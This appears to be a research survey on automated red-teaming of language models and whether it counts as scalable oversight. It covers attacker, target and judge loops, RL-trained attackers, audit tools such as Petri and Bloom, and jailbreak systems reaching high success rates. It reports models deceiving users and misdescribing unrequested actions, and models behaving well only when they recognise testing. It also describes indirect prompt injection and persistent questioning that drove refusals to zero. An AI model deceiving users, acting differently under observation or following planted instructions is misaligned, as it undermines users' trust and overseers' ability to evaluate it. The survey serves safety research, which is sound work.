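# Automated red-teaming as a form of scalable oversight

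## What red-teaming and scalable oversight are

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs or situations that make an AI system behave badly. People can do the searching, but in automated red-teaming a model generates the tests and usually also scores the results. Scalable oversight refers to methods for reliably supervising AI systems when people can't check the systems' work unaided. Some researchers count automated red-teaming among those methods. Others think it does a separate job that oversight also needs, and some doubt that it reveals much about a capable system.

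Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to stress test* (2022) traces the term "red team" to military simulations at the US Department of Defense in the 1960s. The term later became common in cybersecurity, where a company's own staff think like attackers to find weaknesses. Since 2019, Microsoft, Meta and Google have set up red teams for their machine-learning systems, and these teams look for bias and other shortcomings as well as security flaws. The term is therefore broader in AI, where a failure can occur without a break-in or even a malicious user.

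Red-teaming and oversight both serve alignment, which Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe in *AI Alignment* as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Alignment concerns what a system aims at more than what it can do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction testable. It defines a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as some extra training on good examples, would make it do the task well. A model is misaligned if it is capable in this sense but still does the task badly when simply asked. Supervision matters because more skill would not fix that kind of failure.

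### Two definitions of scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes scalable oversight as the problem of training a system when the designer knows what good work looks like, or has some way to find out, but can't practically check often. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The real standard might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass those by pushing the mess under a rug. The robot should also throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Asking the staff would settle each case, but the robot can't ask about everything. The problem is then to make the best use of limited oversight, for instance by combining a few thorough evaluations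 with many quick predictions of what those evaluations would have found.

Six years later, Bowman and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the supervisor's limited competence instead. They define scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays effective after the models reach broadly human-level performance. They also describe it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. A bigger budget does not obviously help, because someone who cannot follow a technical argument may be no better able to grade it after a week than after an hour. Their version of the problem also covers models that try to mislead the supervisor.

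The older definition still applies. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They argue that the volume of this output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. An automated tester might well help with volume, since a model can run far more tests than a person can, but it might do nothing to help a supervisor who cannot tell good work from bad. Whether red-teaming counts as scalable oversight therefore depends partly on which definition is used.

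Researchers also need a way to test whether an oversight method works. Bowman and colleagues use sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenters choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the outcome only at the end. In a simplified first trial, people answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. With the assistant's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with five people on each of two tasks, and the results left out one person per task who did too well unaided. Its standard of success is still demanding, because people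 must end up right, and have good reason to think so, on questions they could not have settled alone.

### Target, attacker and judge

Automated red-teaming involves a target model, an attacker model and a judge. Suppose a cookery website runs a recipe assistant that must never suggest nuts to a user who cannot eat them. This assistant is the target model, the model under test. The attacker model writes messages meant to make it fail. For example, the attacker might mention a nut allergy, ask about soup and bread, and then ask how to decorate a birthday cake. The assistant might recommend marzipan, which contains almonds. The judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another model, then decides whether that reply counts as a failure.

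Marzipan is made largely of ground almonds. A judge that takes this into account marks the reply as a failure, while a judge that only scans for the word "nut" passes it. Results are usually summarized as the attack success rate, which is the share of generated tests that the judge scores as failures. The rate therefore depends on the judge and the attacker as well as the target.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, applied this arrangement to chatbots, but the roles are older. *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a game in which an adversary plays the environment and wins if the agent does something catastrophic. Christiano allowed that a human might judge weak systems, but a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless, so he wanted its judge to be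 a team of humans and AI more competent than the system in training. Red-teaming a powerful model therefore presupposes some answer to the oversight problem, at least for the judge's role.

Developers can also give models more than one of these jobs. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes using more capable models to think up goals for the attacker and judge its success. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* presents automated testing as a complement to manual testing. It also describes using one model to generate attacks, then training a model on the results so that it resists similar attacks. Training a model on inputs found by searching for its failures is called adversarial training. An alignment audit is a broader, structured search for unwanted goals or behaviour in a model, and another model often runs it.

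### Average and worst behaviour

A model's deployment distribution is the set of inputs and situations it encounters in real use, along with how often each occurs. Most of the recipe assistant's users want a quick dinner. Allergies rarely come up, and long conversations that end with a marzipan recipe are even rarer.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* expresses the risk as the probability that a detector C flags the model's response M(x) as catastrophic when the input x is drawn from a distribution D. If D is the deployment distribution and C flags any failure, catastrophic or not, this probability is the model's average failure rate in use. The attack success rate has the same form, except that x comes from the attacker model's tests and C is whatever judge the testers have. Worst-case behaviour concerns whether the model fails on any input at all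 and how bad the worst failure is, regardless of how often failures occur.

These can be far apart. Suppose the website handles a million conversations a month, 2,000 of them mention a nut allergy, and the assistant suggests nuts in ten of those. Its average failure rate is one in 100,000 conversations. The attacker model then writes 1,000 tests, each with an allergy and a dessert in it, and the judge scores 80 as failures, an attack success rate of 8%. Both figures are correct, but converting one to the other requires knowing how often real users write messages like the attacker's. For the worst case, a single genuine failure is enough to show that the assistant does not always respect allergies.

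Developers ordinarily train a model on one set of data and test it on another. This measures average performance, but as DeepMind (2019) pointed out, it leaves open whether performance stays acceptable in the worst case. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* notes that even an average-case guarantee gives no assurance once the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution. If the website started advertising to people with allergies, for example, its figure of one in 100,000 would no longer apply.

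Good average performance may be enough for recipe suggestions in general. The worst case matters when, as *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* puts it, "a single failure could be catastrophic". Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. He counted only inputs where the agent makes a catastrophically bad decision and its observations are ones we have a right to expect it to handle. Without some such limit, the worst case would include situations that could never arise, and a model might fail the standard for reasons that don't matter in practice.

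Even with the limit, worst-case claims are easier to disprove than to prove, because one example shows that a failure exists, but a search that finds none rules failure out only if it was exhaustive. Christiano showed that searching every possible environment would work in principle, given a competent learner and unlimited use of the judge, but that the search grows exponentially. Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with a practical adversary, in the hope that failures the adversary cannot find will not occur in the real world either. He saw serious problems with this approach and did not think it could work on its own.

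### Two uses of an adversary

Debate, one of the best-known proposals for scalable oversight, also relies on an adversary. Two models argue opposing sides, and a weaker judge picks the winner. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a supervisor who cannot assess an answer directly may still be able to judge the debate, because she has seen whether the answer held up against the opposing model's arguments.

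In the marzipan example, a debate would start from a request and a reply that already exist. One model defends the recipe as free of nuts, and its opponent objects that marzipan contains almonds. A judge who had never heard of marzipan can then check the ingredients on a packet. In red-teaming, the attacker model searches for a request that makes the assistant recommend marzipan. It does not argue with anyone, so the judge has to spot the problem some other way.

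The adversary in a debate searches through possible objections to one answer, while the adversary in red-teaming searches through possible inputs. A debate can help a judge evaluate an answer but may reveal nothing about requests that nobody thought to make. Red-teaming can find such a request, though the judge may still be unable to see what is wrong with the reply. A developer can use both, with an attacker model to find the case and a debate to help judge it.

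The two methods also rest on different assumptions, and either assumption could hold without the other. According to BlueDot Impact's *Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight*, a unit from an online course on AI alignment, debate assumes that truthful arguments are more persuasive, while adversarial training of this kind assumes that adversaries can generate realistic inputs even for complex real-world tasks.

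### How the two came to be taught together

Early work did not treat red-teaming as a branch of oversight. Amodei and colleagues suggested something close to automated red-teaming in 2016, when they wrote that an agent might search for situations that a system rates highly but a human would rate poorly. They discussed this under reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in an unintended way, rather than in their chapter on scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues leave red-teaming off their list of oversight techniques, which includes debate and recursive reward modelling, where trained models help people evaluate, and so train, the next model. Ji and colleagues place scalable oversight under learning from feedback, adversarial training under learning when conditions shift, and safety evaluation under assurance. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023),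 from the research organisation FAR AI, also lists adversarial testing as an auditing tool, in a separate row from scalable oversight.

The grouping seems to come largely from teaching. AI Safety Fundamentals was a widely used introductory course. In the edition before 2023, Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* put the paper by Perez and colleagues in week 4, on learning from humans. It put debate in week 5, among methods that break tasks into parts that people can evaluate more easily. The 2023 edition, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, gives task decomposition its own unit, followed by a unit called "Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight" that covers debate and red-teaming together. That unit describes adversarial training as a way to use AI to provide oversight during training. Its optional readings cover problems with the assumptions behind both methods.

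A shared adversary is a reasonable basis for grouping the two methods in one week of a syllabus, but it does not settle whether they solve the same problem. One view is that automated red-teaming is scalable oversight, as the 2023 heading suggests, because models do supervisory work that people could not do at the same scale or, perhaps, with the same skill.

On another view, red-teaming complements oversight. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing alignment into two difficulties. Oversight can be hard because people cannot tell whether an action was good, and stakes can be high because even one bad action is unacceptable. Red-teaming mainly addresses the second difficulty. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly separates attaining good oversight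 from identifying the cases where oversight is needed.

On the most sceptical view, a clean record under red-teaming is only weak evidence of alignment, however many tests were run. The search may have missed the inputs that would trigger bad behaviour. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave well only for that reason.

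## How one model searches for another model's failures

Most later systems build on the loop in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. The attacker model samples a test x, the target model replies with y, and the judge returns a score r(x, y). In the main experiment, this score was the probability that the reply was offensive. The researchers ran the loop half a million times and kept the tests that led to failing replies.

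The loop needs nothing from the target except its replies. Some other methods use a model's internal gradients to search for harmful inputs and tend to find strings of characters that no user would type. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed questions because those could show how a chatbot might fail with real people. The judge can even be a few lines of code, like those they used to detect leaked social security numbers by their format.

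The target in the main experiment was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher, given a different prompt, also served as the attacker. For the judge, the researchers trained a much smaller version of Gopher to spot offensive replies, using conversations in which paid testers had tried to provoke chatbots.

### Four ways to write the tests

Perez and colleagues compared four ways of generating tests. The simplest is zero-shot generation, where the attacker model continues a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and each new question becomes a test. The attacker gets no task-specific training and no examples of successful tests. The researchers typically needed only a few minutes to write a prompt aimed at a new kind of failure.

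Stochastic few-shot generation puts five of those zero-shot questions into the prompt as examples. It picks them at random but favours questions that worked. The chance of picking a question is proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the question's score and T is 0.1, so a question that scored 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one that scored 0.1.

For supervised learning, the researchers fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They made only one pass through this data to keep the attacker from overfitting and generating less varied questions.

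The last method, reinforcement learning, starts from the supervised model. The attacker writes a question, the judge scores the reply, and training makes high-scoring questions more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected score E[r(x, y)]. An attacker could do this by finding the single most reliable question and repeating it forever, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training minimised

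α × KL(attacker, starting model) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement learning loss)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker's probabilities for each next word have moved from those of the starting model. The larger α is, the more training favors keeping the attacker close to ordinary questions over raising its score. The researchers tried values from 0.3 to 0.4.

They also used −log(1 − r) as the reward instead of r itself, which grows steeply as the judge's probability r approaches 1. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 1.6 to the reward, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 2.3. The attacker therefore gains a lot from making an already successful question slightly more reliable, which may have added to the narrowing that followed.

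### Difficulty and diversity

Of the half-million zero-shot questions, 3.7% (18,444) drew offensive replies. Few-shot generation raised the rate while keeping the questions about as varied. Supervised learning reached a similar rate with less variety. Reinforcement learning had a much higher rate, with more than 40% of its questions drawing an offensive reply when α was 0.3, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and training led the attacker to repeat that question.

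Perez and colleagues defined a test's difficulty as its likelihood of causing a failure, and they measured diversity by how little the tests' wording overlapped. None of their main methods beat the others on both. A high attack success rate shows that the attacker is good at producing failures, but it gives little indication of how many kinds of failure the target has. In 1,000 questions, for example, the α = 0.3 attacker would produce more than 400 failures, but many of them might be the same failure. The zero-shot attacker would produce only about 37, and those could easily reveal more separate problems.

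Whether to favor variety or difficulty depends on the purpose. A varied set of questions helps a developer look for problems nobody has thought of, while a difficult set is closer to what a determined adversary would send. At α = 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those from paid human testers.

The automated questions also found some different failures from those the human testers found. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them never appeared in the human testers' conversations. The questions themselves were offensive in 36% of cases for the human testers, 2.3% for zero-shot generation and at most 19% for reinforcement learning. Failures that follow an innocent question seem especially worth finding, since ordinary users ask innocent questions too.

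The researchers sorted the 18,444 failures into 100 clusters of similar questions because there were too many to read carefully. In one cluster, the chatbot went along with dubious premises, which suggested adding training examples where a speaker rejects the premise. The researchers also traced one offensive joke to the training text, where it occurred 546 times.

Changing the prompt or the judge lets the same loop find other failures. A judge that checked for any run of 13 words copied from the training data flagged 1,709 replies to the original half-million questions. When the attacker was prompted to write questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number, and some of those numbers belonged to real people.

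### Paying the attacker for new tests

Adding randomness does not work very well as a fix for a repetitive attacker. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) traces the repetition to two features of the earlier objective. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever has already succeeded, so the attacker converges on a few tests, and the objective does not reward new ones. A heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the attacker varied, but it also keeps the attacker close to a model that may be bad at finding failures.

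Their attacker earns a reward for novelty as well as for failures. If π is the attacker, z its prompt and R(y) the judge's score for the reply, training maximises the expected value of

R(y) − β·KL − λ_E·log π(x|z) + Σ λ_i·B_i(x)

The first two terms are the earlier objective, with β setting the weight of the drift penalty. The third is an entropy bonus, which encourages randomness by favouring tests to which the attacker currently assigns low probability. The B terms are novelty rewards, and both compare a new test with a record of every test the attacker has written during training. One falls as the new test shares more short runs of words with earlier tests. The other compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and falls when the new test rephrases an earlier one. A question about invisibility would receive a high reward the first time and a lower one with each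 repetition.

Hong and colleagues tried this with an attacker of only 137 million parameters. In text continuation tasks, it drew about as many toxic replies as the older reinforcement learning method, with much more varied tests. Against models trained to follow instructions, it also drew more toxic replies than the older method, probably because effective tests were harder to find, so exploration helped.

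They also removed and varied the components one at a time. The entropy bonus alone made the tests slightly more varied in meaning but left the overlap in wording unchanged. Sampling at a higher temperature, another way of adding randomness, helped, but much less than the novelty rewards did. This suggests that an attacker needs some memory of what it has already tried.

The same method found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier rated as toxic from LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model whose developers had reported no toxic replies on an existing set of prompts. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a search for high toxicity scores also finds replies that the classifier wrongly rates as toxic. In one published example, the model replies that a child cannot do anything for a parent, and the classifier rates this 85% likely to be toxic, though the reply is false and rather strange but hardly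 toxic.

*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewarding tests for differing in meaning from past ones encourages diversity at first, but that the effect weakens as training goes on. The weight given to novelty also needs tuning, because a novelty reward that is too large can outweigh the reward for finding failures.

### Choosing the goals separately

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step system from OpenAI. A language model first writes a long list of goals for the attacker, and reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to achieve them. A model without this training is good at listing different ways another model could fail but poor at causing those failures, so most of the variety comes from the list.

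Each goal has its own yes-or-no question for the judge. For the recipe assistant, one goal might be to get it to suggest marzipan to someone with a nut allergy, and the judge's question would be whether the reply recommends marzipan. Another goal and its question might concern pesto, and an attacker that has learned only the marzipan trick gets no reward on that goal.

Even with separate goals, the attacker reused one tactic for all of them, such as asking for everything in the form of a satirical article. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it attempt each goal several times in a row, which they call multi-step reinforcement learning. After each attempt, the attacker is told whether it succeeded and has to write a different attack. From the second attempt on, the diversity reward is 1 minus the attempt's similarity to the closest earlier one.

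Two satirical articles on different subjects would still have dissimilar embeddings, so the system first removes the part of each that the goals account for. It then compares what is left, which should mostly reflect style and tactics.

The full reward is the product of four terms: success, closeness to an example written for the goal, diversity of style, and a length term that is lower for long tests. Closeness applies only to the first attempt, and diversity only to later ones. Because the terms are multiplied, the attacker can't make up for a failed test by being original. The length term keeps the attacker from simply padding tests with irrelevant text to make them look different. Beutel and colleagues also think short tests are more valuable because real people are more likely to come up with them.

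The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and were trained against GPT-4 Turbo. The results below are for the task of getting unsafe replies. Higher diversity figures mean that the tests were less alike.

| How the attacker worked | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one example, no further training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
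| Novelty rewards from Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, multi-step | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, multi-step, reward for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last method still trades success for variety, but the trade-off is much more favorable. Its success rate is 17 percentage points lower than the second method's, and its tests are far more varied. These figures are averages over three training runs, which often differed greatly, especially for the novelty rewards, where the spread was ±42 points.

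In these results, an attack counted as a success if a general classifier flagged the reply as unsafe, whether or not the attacker had met its assigned goal. The attacker's training reward averaged that classifier's score with the answer to a question specific to the goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked the replies against the goals, the single-attempt attacker had met its goal 15% of the time and the multi-step attackers only 3%. The attackers had mostly learned to satisfy the general classifier and ignore their assigned goals. Further tests suggested that the reward for staying close to the example contributed more to diversity than the goal questions did.

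The better evidence for separate goals comes from the paper's other task, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the target reads, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's request. No general classifier can judge whether this worked, because a reply that mentions exercise may be right for one user and absurd for another, so each goal's own question was the only measure of success. The full method raised the success rate from 2% to 35%, while overall diversity fell only from 0.23 to 0.20.

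### From single prompts to whole scenarios

Some failures take more than one message to elicit. Perez and colleagues let their attacker hold conversations of up to 16 turns, and it read the history before writing each new message. In the adversarial conversations, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as they went on. The more often the chatbot had already been offensive, the more likely its next reply was to be offensive.

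An attacker testing agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) has to supply the situation as well as the messages, because an agent may behave badly only when it has access to certain files or has just read a certain email.

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this kind of alignment audit, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to explore. An auditor model, which does the attacker's job, turns this into a scenario by writing the target's background instructions and the user's messages, inventing tools for the target to call, and making up the tools' results. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another continuation. A judge model then scores the whole transcript on a list of traits, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

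A seed for the recipe assistant might describe a user who mentions a nut allergy early on and later asks the assistant to do the shopping. The auditor could give the assistant a simulated tool for ordering groceries and write as a parent planning a party. If the assistant orders marzipan, which contains almonds, and then reports only that the shopping is done, a judge would have to read the full transcript to catch the failure. If the assistant doesn't order marzipan, the auditor can go back to just before the order and, as the parent, paste in a grandmother's cake recipe that calls for it.

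Petri's first trial covered 14 leading models and found cases of deception, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. A typical run in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses 181 seed instructions. Two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each use every seed once, producing 362 transcripts for each target model. Three judge models from different companies score every transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per target.

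The run identified differences between models that a researcher could then check by reading the transcripts. Grok 4, for example, stood out for deceiving users. In its transcripts, it repeatedly did things nobody had asked for and misdescribed them when questioned. Anthropic points out that the size of a score depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing targets on the same seeds.

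Petri 2.0 added a realism classifier to reduce evaluation awareness. The classifier is another model that checks each of the auditor's moves before it reaches the target and sends implausible ones back for a rewrite. Anthropic also revised many seeds, for instance by adding names and places so that the auditor had fewer details to make up. Together, the two changes cut the rate of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. That figure covers only cases where the model's output stated a belief that it was being tested.

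Some tests give the target a tempting opportunity to act without permission. When the scenarios were revised to be more realistic, these opportunities appeared later and among more ordinary material, and some targets missed them. Their lower scores for acting without permission may therefore partly reflect weaker tests.

Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A new add-on, Dish, runs the tests with the target's real system prompt and scaffold, the software that surrounds a model in actual use. Dish can drive Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all coding agents, according to its page on PyPI, an index of Python software. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

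The change log from Meridian Labs, which runs to version 3.0.9, shows some problems with using models in every role. The realism model sometimes refuses to read a disturbing scenario, and Petri now lets the auditor's move through unchecked when this happens. A judge model may also refuse, which leaves the transcript without a score. Both kinds of refusal seem most likely in the most extreme scenarios, which are presumably among the ones a researcher most wants checked.

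Petri tests many behaviours, with a few scenarios for each. Bloom, another open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, tests one behaviour in depth. The researcher describes the behaviour, in as little as one sentence, and Bloom works through four stages. An auditor model reasons about what would count as the behaviour and why it matters, devises varied scenarios that might bring it out, and holds a conversation with the target in each one. A judge then scores every transcript from 0 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Given a sentence about ignoring allergies, Bloom might produce 100 scenarios set in different kitchens and at different dinner parties. Petri 3.0 integrates Bloom, so a researcher can notice something in a broad audit and follow it up in the same tool.

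### Training the auditor

Petri and Bloom both give instructions to a ready-made auditor model instead of training one against the target. This makes them easy to apply to a new behaviour, but, as with zero-shot generation, most of the transcripts will contain nothing of interest if the behaviour is rare.

The research organisation Transluce trains investigator agents, which work backwards from a failure. The investigator receives a response that the target should not give, or a description of one, and proposes prompts likely to produce it. It first learns from ordinary exchanges to predict the message that led to a given reply. Further training favours prompts that make the chosen response more probable. Later rounds discourage strategies that earlier rounds found, much as a novelty reward does.

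Training an auditor can also help in tests of deliberate misuse. Song and Qi (2026) argue in *ANCHOR* that the auditors in tools like Petri are too cooperative to imitate a persistent criminal and may refuse to take part in the worst scenarios. They trained an auditor to play the criminal and gave it a private plan, access to the files the target produced, and a rollback step inspired by Petri's.

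During reinforcement learning, half of that auditor's reward depended on whether its rewritten request still asked for the original harmful thing. Without such a term, an auditor could get the target to comply by asking for something harmless. Refusals were common when the auditor asked directly, but under persistent questioning the refusal rate fell to zero for all eight models that Song and Qi tested. These results show how the models respond to a determined and skilful user, and are weak evidence of how they treat anyone else.

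### Attackers for goals they have not seen

An attacker trained to find one kind of failure may be no use for finding another. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the skill transfers between kinds of failure. The system, from Nvidia, starts with a goal in plain language. A large model writes specific examples of the goal, suggests ways to disguise a request, and draws up a marking scheme. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then learns to write the tests by reinforcement learning. Its reward is 1 for a success, 0 for a properly formatted failure and −0.2 for output the system can't read.

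The best attacker raised the average success rate from 33.89% to 85% on goals it had trained on. On new goals, it reached 29.35%, compared with 20.87% before training. Another version reached 37.8% on new goals, although the researchers had not picked it as the best beforehand. So some of the skill transferred, but much less than the first result suggests.

The two pairs of figures are not strictly comparable, because a model with a marking scheme judged success on the familiar goals, while ready-made detectors, mostly simple programs, judged it on the new ones. The gain on new goals is more convincing in one respect, since the attacker could not have learned the quirks of a detector it had never encountered. But success was zero on some new goals because the large model had changed the goal while adding detail to it, so the attacker was looking for something the detector did not measure.

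Training did not make the attacks more diverse. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse on average than those of the best trained attackers. Padmakumar and colleagues also tried adding a reward for diversity, which sometimes improved both diversity and success on new goals, but sometimes the training collapsed.

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) goes a step further by having a model, GPT-5, design the whole attacking system. In each generation, GPT-5 writes several candidate programs, each with its own way of drafting, testing and revising attacks. The candidate that performs best on a small set of harmful requests gets a full evaluation and joins an archive that GPT-5 consults in the next generation. The programs also inherit records of which attacks failed and which succeeded.

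Within six generations, the search produced a system with a 96% success rate against Llama-2-7B on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 60%. Other runs reached 98% against Llama-3-8B and 100% against Qwen3-8B. The systems also worked on models not used in the search, including GPT-5.1 (100%) and GPT-5.2 (88%), but they succeeded less than half the time against Claude Haiku 4.5.

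After this much selection, high scores could mean that the programs had learned to exploit the judge. Yuan and colleagues asked five people to assess 200 of the replies, and the majority verdict matched the judge's in 88.5% of cases. They also tried a second judge, which grades how useful a harmful reply would be on a scale from 0 to 1. The average against Llama-2-7B was 0.58, far above a rival method's 0.12 but less impressive than the 96% from the first judge. So most of the attacks were real, but many of the replies may have been of little use to an attacker.

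Yuan and colleagues call their system a scalable oversight technique because it improves on its own attempts without human supervision. But it needed a good start from people. The researchers began the archive with two systems they had built from earlier research, and when they removed the stronger one, progress stopped after the second generation.

The designer model's systems were also repetitive, as an attacker's questions had been in the work of Perez and colleagues. Over ten generations against Llama-2-7B, all ten systems used attack templates and recombined earlier attacks, and eight used the same trick for discouraging refusals. All these techniques appear in the published literature, which was presumably in the designer's training data. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues selected systems for the novelty of their successful attacks, and the attacks became more varied over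 the generations.

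## The case that automated red-teaming is scalable oversight

The argument for counting automated red-teaming as scalable oversight has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People cannot write enough tests, or read enough replies, to find the failures of a widely used model.
2. Checking a concrete failure is easier than foreseeing it.
3. Attacker models improve along with target models.
4. Developers can feed the failures they find back into training.
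5. Computing power can therefore stand in for scarce human attention, and supervision can grow with the models.

When an attacker model finds a failure and a judge confirms it, the result is a label, one of the forms of supervision that Bowman and colleagues have in mind. An attacker can produce thousands of these labels, but whether it can keep doing so as models improve depends on the third premise. An attacker that stopped improving might still save people a lot of work, but it wouldn't help them supervise a model whose abilities had surpassed its own.

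### Who holds which premise

Perez and colleagues automated their tests because human annotation is "expensive, limiting the number and diversity of test cases", as they wrote in 2022. Their chatbot then gave more offensive replies than they could read carefully, so people lacked the time to review replies as well as to write tests. Experts are even scarcer, and Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, from 2023, estimates that they need 100 hours or more with a model to understand what it can do in one field. Anthropic had by then spent over 150 hours with biosecurity experts and wanted to turn their knowledge into repeatable automated tests.

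The recipe assistant illustrates the second premise. A developer might never think of marzipan, but once she sees the reply, she can use a list of ingredients to tell whether it was a failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, make a similar point about deception and about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. Public benchmarks already measure these failures, so nobody has to rely on a fallible person to decide whether a fix worked. But they contrast such failures with "hard-to-supervise alignment tasks like scalable oversight". This is a problem for the argument, because the easier a failure is to check, the less anyone needs scalable oversight to check it. A defender can reply that people couldn't find the failure themselves.

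Anthropic has put the most weight on finding and fixing misalignment. Its *Alignment Science Blog* summarises *Putting up Bumpers*, an April 2025 proposal, as the view that even without solving alignment, "we can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment". Chen and colleagues have since automated some of the fixing. Their agents reduced ten kinds of failure, and the agents' best methods beat those that 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours devising. After Anvil, an Anthropic red-teaming system described below, Skye and Eam (2026) proposed a similar repair loop for a model's general safety in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*.

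Anthropic has also committed itself to something like the third premise. When it introduced a safeguards research team in 2025, it listed automated red-teaming among the team's topics, alongside monitoring for misuse and misalignment. By May 2026 it was aiming for a method, "likely involving significant automation", that would outperform the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It hoped the method would "continue leveling up over time" and stay ahead of even state-backed attackers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives a broader reason for automating alignment research: safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

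OpenAI explicitly proposed using computing power in place of human effort in July 2023, when it announced its superalignment programme. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then "use vast amounts of compute to scale our efforts". OpenAI promised the programme 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

Two parts of the plan involved looking for failures. To validate a model, OpenAI would "automate search for problematic behavior". It would also test its entire pipeline by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. OpenAI called this adversarial testing, and it checks the methods for finding failures, whereas ordinary red-teaming looks for unknown failures in a model such as the recipe assistant. The assistant's developer would train a second assistant to slip nuts into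 recipes and then see whether her attacker model and judge caught it. Because she planted the failure herself, she would know if they had missed it.

OpenAI used the term "scalable oversight" for a different part of the plan, in which AI systems help people evaluate work that is hard to judge. It listed automated search under validation. The plan is good evidence that OpenAI believed computing power could replace some human effort, but it doesn't support calling the search scalable oversight. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

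### Whether attackers keep pace

The early evidence concerns human attackers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected nearly 39,000 attacks by crowdworkers on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. According to an Anthropic memo on the research, the models also differed in their safety measures. Some had none, and some had only a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless replies. Others used a system that generated several replies and chose among the least harmful, and the rest had been trained on human feedback.

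Only the models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew; size made little difference for the other three types. Size therefore seemed to make this kind of safety training work better. The attackers were ordinary people, and they were already having less success against the largest models trained on human feedback, which were far weaker than anything a leading company would release now.

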